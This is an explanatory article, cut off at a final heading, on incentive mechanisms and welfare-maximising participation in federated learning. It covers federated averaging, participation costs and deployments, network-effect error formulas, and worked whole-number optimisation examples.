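# Incentive mechanisms for socially optimal participation in federated learning

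## Federated learning, participation and welfare

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without bringing the data together. The parties, usually called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated copy to a coordinating server, which combines the copies into one model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for phones, which hold messages and photos that are useful for training but private.

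In federated learning, each client bears the cost of its own training, but the improved model benefits many others. Clients are usually free to stay out, so the number that join can differ from the number that would be best for everyone together. An incentive mechanism is a set of rules, usually payments, designed to close that gap.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging. A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them little by little so that the model's errors on some data shrink. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters. Each chosen client adjusts the parameters on its own data, typically in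 several passes, and sends the new list back. The data stay where they are. The server then averages the lists, giving more weight to clients with more data:

w_new = Σ (n_i / n) · w_i

Here w_i is the list that client i returned, n_i is its number of training examples, and n is the total for all clients in the round. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The next round starts from the average, and the server repeats the process until the model is good enough.

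Averaging two good models can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging therefore starts all the clients in a round from the same parameters. The same experiments showed that beyond a certain point extra clients helped less and less, which is why the server selects only a fraction of them in each round.

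### What taking part costs, and what it brings

Training a model on a phone uses computing time, battery and bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, when the owner would hardly notice the computing time and battery use, and the bandwidth would not count against a data plan. On a phone keyboard, the owner also does no extra work to provide labels, the right answers that a model learns from, because the next word typed is the word the model was trying to predict.

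Organisations that take part in federated learning have expenses besides computing. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations. Few of them worried about computing, because their models and datasets were small. They talked about engineers' time, matching data formats (one client's "address" is another's "location"), and the need for approval from each legal team. In medicine, the data also has to be labelled. RACOON, a German hospital network, holds more than 14,000 curated sets of CT scans, but according to *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), its published federated training used 582 annotated scans. The work of annotation is presumably part of the reason.

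Clients also give up some privacy by participating, because their updates carry traces of the raw data even though the data never move. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that, for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user has typed. In *From Pilots to Production*, a review of federated projects at US national laboratories and elsewhere, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) treat such leakage as a standing risk that any production system has to manage. A company also has a commercial reason to worry about leakage, since its data may be what gives it an edge over the other clients.

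Against all this the client gets a better model than it could train alone. Kotevska and colleagues describe a run in which four supercomputers each held a different branch of a chemistry dataset. The shared model's test loss, a measure of error, fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and the model consistently beat the one that each machine trained by itself. A smaller demonstration by the chip maker NVIDIA, on predicting where proteins settle in a cell, has figures for each site:

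| Site | Training samples | Accuracy alone | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,844 | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 2,921 | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 2,151 | 79.2% | 82.1% |

All three sites gained, the one with the least data by 3.6 points and the one with the most by 2.4. A vendor's demonstration with three sites is weak evidence, but the pattern fits a complaint Kuo and colleagues heard in interviews that those who contribute least to a shared model often benefit most. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, adds that federation can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, so some clients may not benefit even when average accuracy rises.

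A client may also try to get the model without helping to train it. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe free riders that return the model they just received, sometimes with a little noise added so that they seem to have trained it. Training usually still succeeds, but the resulting model is worse.

### Who uses it in 2026, and who gets paid

The largest federated learning deployments run on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and more than thirty language models that Google trained this way and launched in Gboard, its Android keyboard.

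A later paper, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026), counts the phones that took part when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones. Over that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. The server never sent a task to 20.5 million of the rest, and the other 6.5 million received one but could not finish it. Owners can opt out, but scheduling, not owners' unwillingness, limited participation among the phones in this count.

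Google's newer system avoids the problem by having each phone upload its data once, in encrypted form, and training the model on servers whose hardware hides the data even from the people operating them. This reduces the phone's work to roughly that of one upload. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and all of them went into the model.

When the clients are organisations, there are far fewer of them and each one's decision to participate matters more. Kotevska and colleagues report that three US nuclear weapons laboratories have trained models on proprietary data spread across their sites. Banks have trained fraud detectors together, and hospitals have trained models on medical records. In health care, though, *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* cites a review in which only ten of 107 studies reported real deployment across clinical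 sites. Installing the software also doesn't mean a hospital will train with it. RACOON's platform was running at all 38 German university hospitals, but only six took part in the published training. The large exception is FeTS, a tumour-imaging project that trained across 71 sites.

Most clients receive no money. Google's account of Gboard describes an opt-out but no payment. Researchers have proposed many incentive mechanisms for federated learning, but the organisations and platforms interviewed by Kuo and colleagues do not actively consider them. They settle incentives beforehand by teaming up with organisations of similar size, requiring roughly equal contributions, signing contracts, and giving everyone the finished model. This works, but it excludes organisations much larger or smaller than the rest. One interviewee mentioned a project that compensated its clients for joining.

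Other exceptions include the US National Cancer Institute (2026), which is funding four institutions this year to train in its federated network, and the drug company Eli Lilly, which offers access to models instead of money. Through its TuneLab platform, Lilly lets selected biotech firms use models trained on years of its research data and expects them to contribute training data in return, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. Buntz's *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (2025) explains that the firms run the models on their own machines and send back only updates. The law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) treats this exchange of training for access as one of the recognised forms of AI contract.

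Some blockchain platforms pay clients in cash or something close to it. FLock pays them in its own tokens under a scheme announced in *Introducing FL Alliance* (2025) and first opened as a closed beta. Clients must deposit tokens to join. In each round, some clients train and others vote on the result. If the vote goes well, those who trained earn a reward in proportion to their deposit, and if it goes badly, they lose deposited tokens. This discourages sabotage, but the size of a client's deposit is a poor guide to how much its data helped others. A related kind of distributed training comes closer to paying for usefulness. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet, joining and leaving as they liked. Its reward system, Gauntlet, was introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025)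 and scores the updates that each participant sends. The purpose is more to gather computing power from strangers than to protect private data.

Some drug companies have joined federated networks, but BioCentury's *federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) calls it an open question how many more will join when one company's valuable data improve a model that others then use.

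### Three forms of participation

"Taking part" can mean different things, and theorems about one meaning do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest form of participation is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a hospital signs the contract or a phone's owner leaves training switched on. The number of clients that train is the participation count, K. When clients differ, researchers commonly sort them into types, each with its own data size and cost, and write K_i for the number of type i clients that train.

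A client can also choose how often to train, either as a number of rounds or as a probability of taking part in each round. If ten clients each take part with probability 0.3, a round has three clients on average, though some rounds may have none. In practice the server often limits how often a client can train. In the older Gboard system, a phone could contribute at most once every 144 hours, which for an English model meant at most eight of the first 5,000 rounds.

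The client's third choice is how much of its data to train on, from none to all of it. Through the weights n_i / n, this amount also determines how far the client pulls the average towards its own data. Many mechanisms base payments on it because it is easy to count. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that it is a crude measure, since a large amount of poor data may not improve the model.

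### Welfare, equilibrium and payments

The model value, v(K), is how much a model trained by K clients is worth to one client, in money. *Welfare*, W(K), is the sum of everyone's benefits minus the costs of the clients that train. Payments cancel out because whatever one party pays, another receives.

A *payment* is a transfer between the server and a client in either direction, so a fee is a negative payment. A client that trains at cost c and receives payment p ends up with v(K) + p − c. Zeng and colleagues write the client's profit as p − c and count a share of the finished model as one kind of payment. That suits a client that sells its effort to a company. When clients use the model themselves, it is safer to keep v(K) separate, because a client can value the model even if it doesn't help train it.

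A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each client, where no client can gain by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria or none (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*), so finding one is not enough to predict what clients will do.

Three further terms describe what a good payment scheme should achieve. *Budget balance* means that the payments the server makes equal the payments it collects, so it needs no outside money. Both surveys use the same term for a looser condition, that total payments stay within a given budget. *Individual rationality* means that every client does at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. This is harder to achieve if clients that stay out still receive the model than if they get nothing. *Truthfulness*, or incentive compatibility, means that no client gains by misreporting its cost or its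 value. It matters because the server usually has to ask clients for these figures and cannot check them.

### An example with ten clients

The following example is made up, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Ten identical clients each decide, yes or no, whether to train. Training costs a client 25. Every client values the model at

v(K) = 60 − 60/(K + 1)

and all ten receive it, whether they trained or not. The server neither gains nor loses anything itself.

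| Clients that train, K | Value to each client, v(K) | Added by the latest client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | 48 | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 0.5 |

The curve has the general shape that McMahan and colleagues saw, with each new client adding less than the one before. The money values are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, because the clients Kuo and colleagues interviewed had trouble translating a model's test scores into effects on their business.

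Suppose two clients are training and a third is thinking about it. If it joins, the model's value to it rises from 40 to 45. It would pay 25 to gain 5, so it stays out. But the other nine clients would gain 5 each as well, which makes 50 in all, twice what the training costs. In general, when K clients already train, one more joins of its own accord only if

v(K + 1) − v(K) ≥ 25

while its joining makes the group as a whole better off whenever

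10 × [v(K + 1) − v(K)] > 25.

The central problem of participation in federated learning is that each client weighs the cost of training against only its own gain, while the socially optimal choice would count the gain to all clients. In this example, one client trains if nobody pays, but four would be best.

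## How each additional client changes the shared model

In the example with ten clients, every client that joined improved the model for everyone, but in practice a new client can also make it worse. Its data help average out random errors in the other clients' data, but they also pull the shared parameters towards values that suit the new client, whose circumstances may differ from everyone else's.

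Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculated both effects exactly for a very simple task. Picture three hospitals that each want to know an average for their own patients, such as how well a procedure works there. Single measurements scatter around a hospital's true average with a variance of 10. The true averages also differ from hospital to hospital, with a variance of 1. Each hospital can rely on its own figure or share a common one, and its expected squared error is then:

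| Patients measured per hospital | Alone | Two share | Three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With 5 patients, a hospital's own average has an error of 10/5 = 2. That is more than the variance between hospitals, so sharing helps. With 25 patients, the error is 0.4, and sharing does more harm than good because it mixes in other hospitals' averages. Sharing stops helping at 10 patients, which is the ratio of the variance within hospitals to the variance between them.

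When the hospitals differ in size, the same newcomer can help one and harm another. Suppose one hospital has 25 patients and the other two have 5 each. The large hospital's error falls from 0.40 to 0.39 when one small hospital joins it, then rises to 0.41 when the second joins. The first small hospital's error falls both times, from 2 to 1.72 to 1.55.

### An error formula for clients of different sizes

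Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects*, derived a single error figure for a group whose clients hold different amounts of data. They kept it in an extended version, *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026):

ε = (dγ²/K²) · Σ K_i/D_i + ((K − 1)/K) · σ²

Here ε is the generalization error, the shared model's average error on new data. K and K_i are participation counts as before, and each type-i client has D_i examples. The model bases each prediction on d features, which are input numbers such as the pixel values of an image. The noise in the labels has variance γ², and σ² measures how much the right model varies from client to client.

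The part with γ² is the noise term. A type-i client that trains alone gets an error of dγ²/D_i from the noise in its labels. Averaging K clients' models partly cancels these independent errors, so the noise term is their sum divided by K². If every client has D examples, the noise term is dγ²/(KD), and doubling the number of clients halves it.

The mismatch term, which contains σ², is zero for a lone client, whose model fits its own data. It rises to 0.5σ² with two clients and 0.9σ² with ten, and never exceeds σ². Most of the harm from mismatch therefore comes from adding the first few clients.

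The formula rests on strong assumptions. It extends a result for clients of equal size from *Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). That paper assumes a linear model, where each label is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Each client's weights are a shared set plus the client's own Gaussian departures, which are what Li and colleagues mean by Gaussian "local features". The paper also assumes that each client has many more examples than there are features. For the units to agree, σ² has to be the total variance over all d features, which Donahue and Kleinberg write out as a sum in their version.

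The formula also assumes that the server gives every client's model the same weight, which standard federated averaging does not do. Li and colleagues' own training objective weights clients by data size.

The formula also measures error on the participants' own data. For a client that uses the model without having trained it, the same assumptions give a mismatch term of ((K + 1)/K) · σ², which falls as K grows, so a wider mix of participants helps that client even where it hurts the participants. Li and colleagues use the same ε for both groups, which matters when they charge clients that only use the model.

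### When a newcomer lowers the error

The network effect of a newcomer is the change in ε when it joins, counted as positive if the error falls. By Theorem 1 of both papers, a newcomer with D examples lowers the error, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when

1/D ≤ ((2K + 1)/K²) · Σ K_i/D_i − ((K + 1)/K) · σ²/(dγ²)

The amount of data the newcomer must bring depends on how much the existing participants have and how different the clients are. As σ² grows, the right-hand side shrinks and the newcomer needs more. Once the right-hand side reaches zero, no amount of data is enough.

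If the clients' data are alike (σ² = 0), the condition becomes D ≥ H · K/(2K + 1), where H is the harmonic mean of the existing data sizes, an average that small values pull down strongly. A newcomer needs at least a third as much data as the existing client when K = 1, 5/11 of H when K = 5, and nearly half of H when K is very large. The one-third threshold that Li and colleagues give as a general rule is correct only for K = 1.

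### Four patterns as more clients of one type join

Theorem 2 describes how the shared model changes as clients of the same type j keep joining an existing group. Theorem 1 determines whether the first newcomer improves the model. The effect of later newcomers depends on whether dγ²/D_j, the error a type-j client would have if it trained alone, is larger than σ².

The second comparison works because, with very many clients, the noise averages out and ε approaches σ². If a type-j client alone would do worse than σ², the group's error eventually falls towards σ², so late joiners help. If the client would do better, the error eventually rises towards σ², so late joiners hurt. The error can change direction at most once, because ε is a quadratic function of one over the number of participants.

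| | Late joiners help (D_j below dγ²/σ²) | Late joiners hurt (D_j above dγ²/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| First newcomer helps | Region II: error falls throughout | Region I: error falls, then rises |
| First newcomer hurts | Region IV: error rises, then falls | Region III: error rises throughout |

In Region I, clients with plenty of data join a group whose model is still noisy. The first few supply data the group badly needs, and the rest mainly add mismatch. In Region II, the clients are fairly similar and the newcomers have enough data to help from the start. In Region III, the group already has an accurate model and gains nothing from clients unlike its own members. In Region IV, clients with little data join clients with much more, and the noise they add is harmful until there are enough of them for it to cancel out.

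Participation by the clients with the most data eventually hurts, because such a client could get an error below σ² by training alone, while a large group sharing one model cannot. The same threshold, dγ²/σ², determines which clients train at all in Li and colleagues' welfare optimum.

### Five large clients joined by small ones

Suppose that σ² = 0, so the mismatch term disappears, and that five clients with 300 examples each are training. Clients with 50 examples then join one at a time. After x of them have joined, the formula reduces to

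ε = (dγ²/300) · (5 + 6x)/(5 + x)²

The table sets the starting error at 100. Its last column gives the smallest data size that, according to Theorem 1, the next client to join can have without raising the error.

| Small clients that have joined | Error | Examples the next one needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 137 |
| 1 | 153 | 76 |
| 2 | 173 | 58 |
| 3 | 180 | 50 |
| 4 | 179 | 45 |
| 5 | 175 | 41 |
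| 10 | 144 | 34 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 |

The error peaks at three newcomers. Each small client lowers the group's average amount of data, so the next one needs less data to reduce the error, and the fourth newcomer's 50 examples are just enough.

Li and colleagues (2026) report that both the predicted and measured curves peak at four. The predicted peak should be at three, because their expression for the turning point in the example with two types of clients gives 2.86 here, which rounds up to three. The formula's values at three and four differ by only 0.4%, so a measured peak at four would not be evidence against the formula.

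After the error peaks, each new client lowers it, but it returns to its starting level only when the twentieth joins. If only ten small clients join, the error is 44% higher than if none had joined.

If the small client trained alone, its error would be 30 times that of the five large clients. By joining first, it cuts its own error by 95% and raises theirs by 53%. It too would be better off staying out if it could have the finished model without training.

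The error rises only because clients are weighted equally. Donahue and Kleinberg's formula weights clients by data size, and with σ² = 0 the error is the noise variance divided by the total number of examples. The first small client would raise that total from 1,500 to 1,550 and lower the error by 3%. With similar data and ordinary federated averaging, this theory gives no reason to turn small clients away.

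### The test on 20 Raspberry Pis

Li and colleagues tested the formula on 20 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) connected over Wi-Fi to a desktop machine that acted as the server. Ten clients had little data, five had a medium amount and five had the most. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, these amounts were 50, 120 and 300 images, and the clients trained a logistic regression, a model that turns weighted sums of pixels into probabilities, for 500 rounds. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the amounts were 1,400, 3,200 and 8,000 images, and the clients trained a small neural network for 600 rounds. They averaged 30 runs, used the loss on separate test images as ε, and plotted it against the predicted error as small clients joined.

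On MNIST, when the five large clients were already training, the measured loss rose and then fell, as predicted. When the five medium clients were training instead, it fell throughout. In that case the formula predicts a rise of about 3% with the first small client and a return to exactly the starting level with the second, but a rise that small would be hard to see. On SVHN, the measured loss also followed the predicted trend.

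This is decent evidence that the rise and fall can happen, but much weaker evidence for the formula itself. The predicted and measured curves have separate vertical scales, so only their shapes can be compared, and the size of the rise remains untested. Both experiments also gave all clients the same mix of data, which sets σ² to zero. The mismatch term therefore played no part, and Regions I and III could not occur. (The 2024 paper lists III and IV as the regions possible in this case, but the 2026 paper correctly lists II and IV.) Li and colleagues ran experiments on the image collection CIFAR-10 with dissimilar clients, but used them to compare payment rules.

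The MNIST test also falls far outside the formula's assumptions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and no client had more than 300 images, so the clients had fewer examples than features. For Gaussian inputs, Donahue and Kleinberg's exact expression for a client training alone divides by the number of examples minus the number of features minus one, and dγ²/D is a good approximation only when examples greatly outnumber features. It is unclear why the loss rose at all if the server weighted clients by data size. Either the server averaged them equally, or something outside the formula raised the loss, such as every client taking the same number of training steps regardless of how much data it had.

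Training the neural network is also non-convex, meaning that the error has many low points and where training ends depends on where it starts. No theorem here covers non-convex training, and d and γ² have no obvious counterparts in such a network. Results from one small network on one dataset suggest that small clients can raise the error at first, but they are no reason to trust Theorem 1's exact data requirement for a hospital's imaging model.

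Liang and colleagues provide separate evidence that mismatch matters for neural networks. They split CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten kinds of object, so that each client held only two. On clients' own kinds of image, the shared model was right 59% of the time and the models clients trained alone were right 88% of the time. Part of that gap arises because telling two kinds apart is easier than telling ten apart. On images from a new client, the shared model still scored 59%, but the separately trained models, even when combined, scored 10%, no better than guessing. This fits the difference between participants and outsiders in the theory.

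Clients can avoid much of the harm by blending the shared model with their own. In Liang and colleagues' linear setting, the best share for the client's own model is σ²/(σ² + dγ²/D). For the three hospitals with 25 patients each, that share is 71%, and the blend's error is 0.32, compared with 0.4 for a hospital's own model and 0.8 for the shared model. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that with the best blend, every additional client of equal size lowers the error. To that extent, negative network effects from mismatch result from making every client use the same model.

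### Simpler measures of the model's value

To compare the model's error with costs, we must first convert it into a monetary value. Li and colleagues assume that this value rises faster and faster as the error falls toward σ². In their experiments they set it to 40 · ε⁻¹⁶, so cutting the error by 5% more than doubles the model's value. The welfare gains they report depend on this very steep curve.

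Most work on incentives uses something simpler. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, take the model's accuracy to depend only on the total number of examples, m:

accuracy = max(0, a − 2√(k/m))

Here a is the best accuracy attainable and k measures how hard the task is. With the illustrative values a = 0.9 and k = 81, the model is useless up to 400 examples, then reaches 45% accuracy at 1,600 and 67.5% at 6,400. Above the minimum the curve is concave, so each extra example adds less than the one before. More data never lowers accuracy, under the assumption that all clients draw on the same kind of data.

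The minimum performance a model needs to be useful affects participation. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker, which gets no value from its data until the system is good enough to pass safety regulation. If the group is still well below such a threshold, one more client adds no value by itself, although several joining together might.

*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) keeps the concave curve but lets each device's maximum accuracy depend on its own data. More data still never lower any device's accuracy. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) comes closer to the mismatch term, because a client's payoff improves with the total amount of data and with how closely the other participants' data resemble its own.

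A different approach is to fix the accuracy and count how long training takes to reach it. Buratto, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory*, simulated 50 clients that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, each joining any given round with the same probability. They counted the rounds until accuracy had stayed at 73% or more for three rounds running:

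| Probability of joining a round | Clients per round, on average | Rounds needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 74.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 38.25 |

Going from 5 to 25 clients per round nearly halved the training time, while adding another ten saved less than two rounds. The fitted curve puts the best participation probability at about 0.61 even when participation has no cost, which would mean that more clients slow training beyond that point. But the measurements stop at 0.7, where results varied between runs by more than the differences being compared, so the apparent slowdown may well be noise.

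## Finding the best number of participants in whole numbers

Once the model has a value in money, the best participation count is the K with the highest welfare. If all N clients receive the model and training costs each participant c, welfare is

W(K) = N · v(K) − cK

### The marginal condition

If participation came in any amount, like fuel, calculus would find the best K. Raising K slightly raises the total benefit at the rate N · v′(K), where v′ is the slope of the value curve, and raises the total cost at the rate c. More participation is worth having as long as the benefit rises faster than the cost. With a value curve that flattens out, the optimum lies where the two rates are equal:

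N · v′(K) = c

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) applies this condition to amounts of data. Each client chooses how many examples to contribute, and a weight w_ij measures how useful client j's examples are to client i. Welfare is highest when the total value of each client's last example to everyone it helps equals the cost of contributing it. Data that help many clients therefore justify a higher contribution cost. In the simplest case, where all data are equally useful to everyone, the paper's value curve can have the same shape as the one in the ten-client example, v(K) = 60 − 60/(K + 1).

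Treating the number of examples as continuous does little harm when a client has thousands of them, but the same approximation is less safe for the number of clients. In the ten-client example, the condition 600/(K + 1)² = 25 gives K = √24 − 1 ≈ 3.90, but the number of participating hospitals must be whole.

### The same condition for whole clients

For whole clients, the first difference ΔW(K) = W(K + 1) − W(K) takes the place of the slope. It is the extra benefit to everyone from one more participant, minus that participant's cost. If K\* is the best count, neither of its neighbours can be better, so

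ΔW(K\*) ≤ 0 ≤ ΔW(K\* − 1)

At the optimal number of participants K\*, adding another client would not increase welfare, and the last client to join did not reduce it. Only the first condition applies when K\* = 0, and only the second when K\* = N.

| Participants, K | Total benefit, 10 · v(K) | Total cost | Welfare, W(K) | ΔW(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 300 | 25 | 275 | 75 |
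| 2 | 400 | 50 | 350 | 25 |
| 3 | 450 | 75 | 375 | 5 |
| 4 | 480 | 100 | 380 | −5 |
| 5 | 500 | 125 | 375 | −10.7 |
| 10 | 545.5 | 250 | 295.5 | – |

The first difference changes sign at K = 4, so four participants are best. The fractional optimum of K = 3.90 would give a welfare of 380.05, so restricting K to whole numbers barely lowers welfare here.

In the table, the fourth client adds 30 to the total benefit and the fifth adds 20, so the server only needs to know that the cost of training is between 20 and 30 to conclude that four is the best count. At a cost of exactly 30, three and four are equally good.

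Who receives the model matters much more. If only the participants get it, welfare is K · (v(K) − 25), which rises up to K = 10, where it reaches 295. All ten should then train, because that is the only way for a client to benefit. If everyone gets the model, six of the ten don't need to train, and welfare is 380.

### When checking the neighbours is enough

The condition compares K\* only with the counts next to it. That is enough if W is concave, meaning that each additional participant adds no more to welfare than the one before. Murota (2022), in *Discrete Convex Analysis*, a survey of optimization over whole numbers, writes this property as W(K − 1) + W(K + 1) ≤ 2W(K). Once the first difference is zero or negative, it stays that way, so no count larger than K\* can do better. By the same reasoning in reverse, no smaller count can do better either.

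Without concavity, the condition can hold at the wrong number of participants. Suppose a regulator bans any model worth less than 45 to a client, so that one or two participants produce nothing usable. Then W(1) = −25 and W(2) = −50, while welfare from three participants onwards is the same as before. Zero participants satisfies the condition because adding one client lowers welfare by 25. Four participants also satisfies it, with welfare of 380. The condition can fail in the same way when small clients join large ones and the error rises before it falls.

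### Rounding a fractional answer

Comparing welfare at the whole numbers on either side of the fractional optimum and keeping the better one always works for a single count and a concave W, because welfare rises up to the fractional optimum and falls after it. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer for 3.90, but it can fail in other cases. If training cost 290, the marginal condition would give K = 0.44, which rounds to zero, even though welfare would be 10 with one participant and 0 with none.

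Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, find the best whole number of rounds rather than participants. They calculate how many rounds a prying server should spend trying to reconstruct a client's data, then compare the two neighbouring whole numbers. *Cost-Effective Federated Learning Design* (2020) treats the numbers of participants, local training steps and rounds as continuous to minimise a mix of time and energy, then rounds the results to whole numbers. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* gives a simple formula for the welfare-maximising number of participants, but only if that number need not be whole.

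With several types of client, rounding each fractional count up or down can miss the whole-number optimum. *A Decomposition Algorithm for Nested Resource Allocation Problems* (2014) uses a theorem by Hochbaum that limits the distance between the fractional and whole-number optima. The theorem applies when a fixed total is divided among n uses and the benefit of each use depends only on its own share, with diminishing returns. In some whole-number optimum, every share is then less than n below or less than 1 above its value in the fractional optimum. With three types of client, n is 3, so there are at most four whole numbers to check for each type, or 64 combinations.

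### "All or none" by type

In the ten-client example, some clients should train while others, identical to them, stay out. Li and colleagues arrive at a very different pattern. They first show that every client should receive the model, because another copy costs nothing. Welfare is therefore N · U(ε) − Σ K_i C_i, where U(ε) is the value to one client of a model with error ε, and C_i is a type-i client's cost.

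Their Proposition 1 divides the types at the threshold dγ²/σ², the data size at which a client training alone would have an error of σ². If no type is above the threshold, then in the optimum either all or none of the clients of each type train. If some type is above it, no clients of the types at or below it train, and all, some or none of the clients of each type above it may train.

The reason for "all or none" is easiest to see with a single type. Let e = dγ²/D be the error of one client training alone. The error formula then becomes

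ε − σ² = (e − σ²)/K

Below the threshold e is larger than σ², so the gap t = ε − σ² is positive and shrinks as clients join. Differentiating the model's value twice with respect to K gives

d²U/dK² = (t/K²) · (t · U″ + 2U′)

Li and colleagues assume that the expression in the second bracket is never negative, so (ε − σ²)U″ + 2U′ ≥ 0. The value of the model is therefore convex in K, which means that each new client adds at least as much value as the one before. Costs rise linearly, so welfare is also convex and is highest at one end of the range of K. If adding a client increases welfare, adding each remaining client increases it by at least as much.

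The argument carries over to several types. The assumption amounts to saying that U is convex in 1/(ε − σ²), and according to the error formula

1/(ε − σ²) = K² / Σ K_i(e_i − σ²)

which is itself convex in the counts. Welfare is then convex in all the counts together, and its maximum lies at a corner, where every type is fully in or fully out.

The error formula is undefined at K = 0, so the lower end of the range needs care. If a model with unlimited error is worth nothing, welfare falls to zero there and only the two ends of the range need checking. If even a very bad model is worth something, K = 1 needs checking too. If a client's data size is exactly at the threshold, the error is σ² however many such clients train, so one participant is enough, although Proposition 1 puts these clients in the all-or-none group.

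### How much depends on the value curve

The result that either all clients or none should participate depends on the assumption about value. Suppose the clients in the ten-client example have similar data, so that σ² = 0 and the error is proportional to 1/K. Their value curve then flattens as K grows, which violates the assumption, and the best count is four of ten. The all-or-none result does not hold for flattening curves, which most work on incentives uses, although Li and colleagues write that their analysis is the same for other value functions.

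The assumption that value is convex and increasing in 1/(ε − σ²) can also fail for the curve in the paper's own experiments, U(ε) = 40 · ε⁻¹⁶. When σ² is above zero, that curve meets the assumption only for errors of at least 17σ²/15, about 13% above σ². No realistic value curve can meet it at every error above σ², because value would have to grow without limit as the error approaches σ², and a model's value is finite.

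Take 20 identical clients with σ² = 1, an error of 2 for each when training alone, and a cost of 16. With the experimental curve, welfare is

W(K) = 800 · (K/(K + 1))¹⁶ − 16K

Social welfare peaks at 48.8 with K = 18 participants, compared with 46.5 under full participation. Each additional participant up to the eighth adds more welfare than the one before, and each later one adds less than the one before. Choosing only between full participation and none is a decent approximation in this case, since it loses about 5% of the maximum welfare.

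Li and colleagues give conditions under which the group with the highest welfare is also the group with the lowest error, so costs can be left out of the search. Roughly, every client that would improve the model must add more total value than its training costs. In the ten-client example, this holds and all ten should train if training costs each client less than 5.45, the total benefit that the tenth client adds.

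### Two versions of the condition for partial participation

For types above the threshold, Proposition 1 allows part of a type to train. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues describes that part as a whole number K_j at which the slope ∂W/∂K_j is zero, but such a number almost never exists. In the ten-client example, the slope of W is 12.5 at K = 3 and −1 at K = 4, and it passes through zero at 3.90. A planner who considered only zero clients, all ten, and whole numbers with a slope of zero would choose all ten, for a welfare of 295, although choosing four would give 380. If the cost were 24, the slope would be zero at exactly four, and the method would happen to work.

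The 2026 version by Li and colleagues replaces the slope with first differences:

ΔL(K_j) ≤ 0 ≤ ΔL(K_j − 1)

Here L is welfare plus a term for applications that require the error to stay below some limit ε_req:

L = W + λ · [1/(ε − σ²) − 1/(ε_req − σ²)]

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for missing the limit. Without a limit, λ is zero, L equals W, and the condition is the first-difference condition from the example earlier in this section. The corrected condition gives a whole-number candidate where the older version usually gave none. The welfare of each candidate still has to be compared with welfare when no one participates and when everyone does.

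The term with λ can also penalise a model that meets the error limit. Suppose σ² = 1, the limit is 1.5, and one data-rich client alone reaches an error of 0.8. The model meets the limit, but the bracket equals −5 − 2 = −7, so L penalises it. The bracket has the right sign only when the error and the limit are on the same side of σ², and only clients above the threshold can push the error below σ².

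Multipliers can also miss some solutions when quantities must be whole numbers. *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis* (Fox, 1966) studies whole-number problems with a single constraint. Its incremental methods produce allocations that no other allocation beats on both benefit and use of the limited resource, but they produce all such allocations only in a special case.

### One data-rich client is enough

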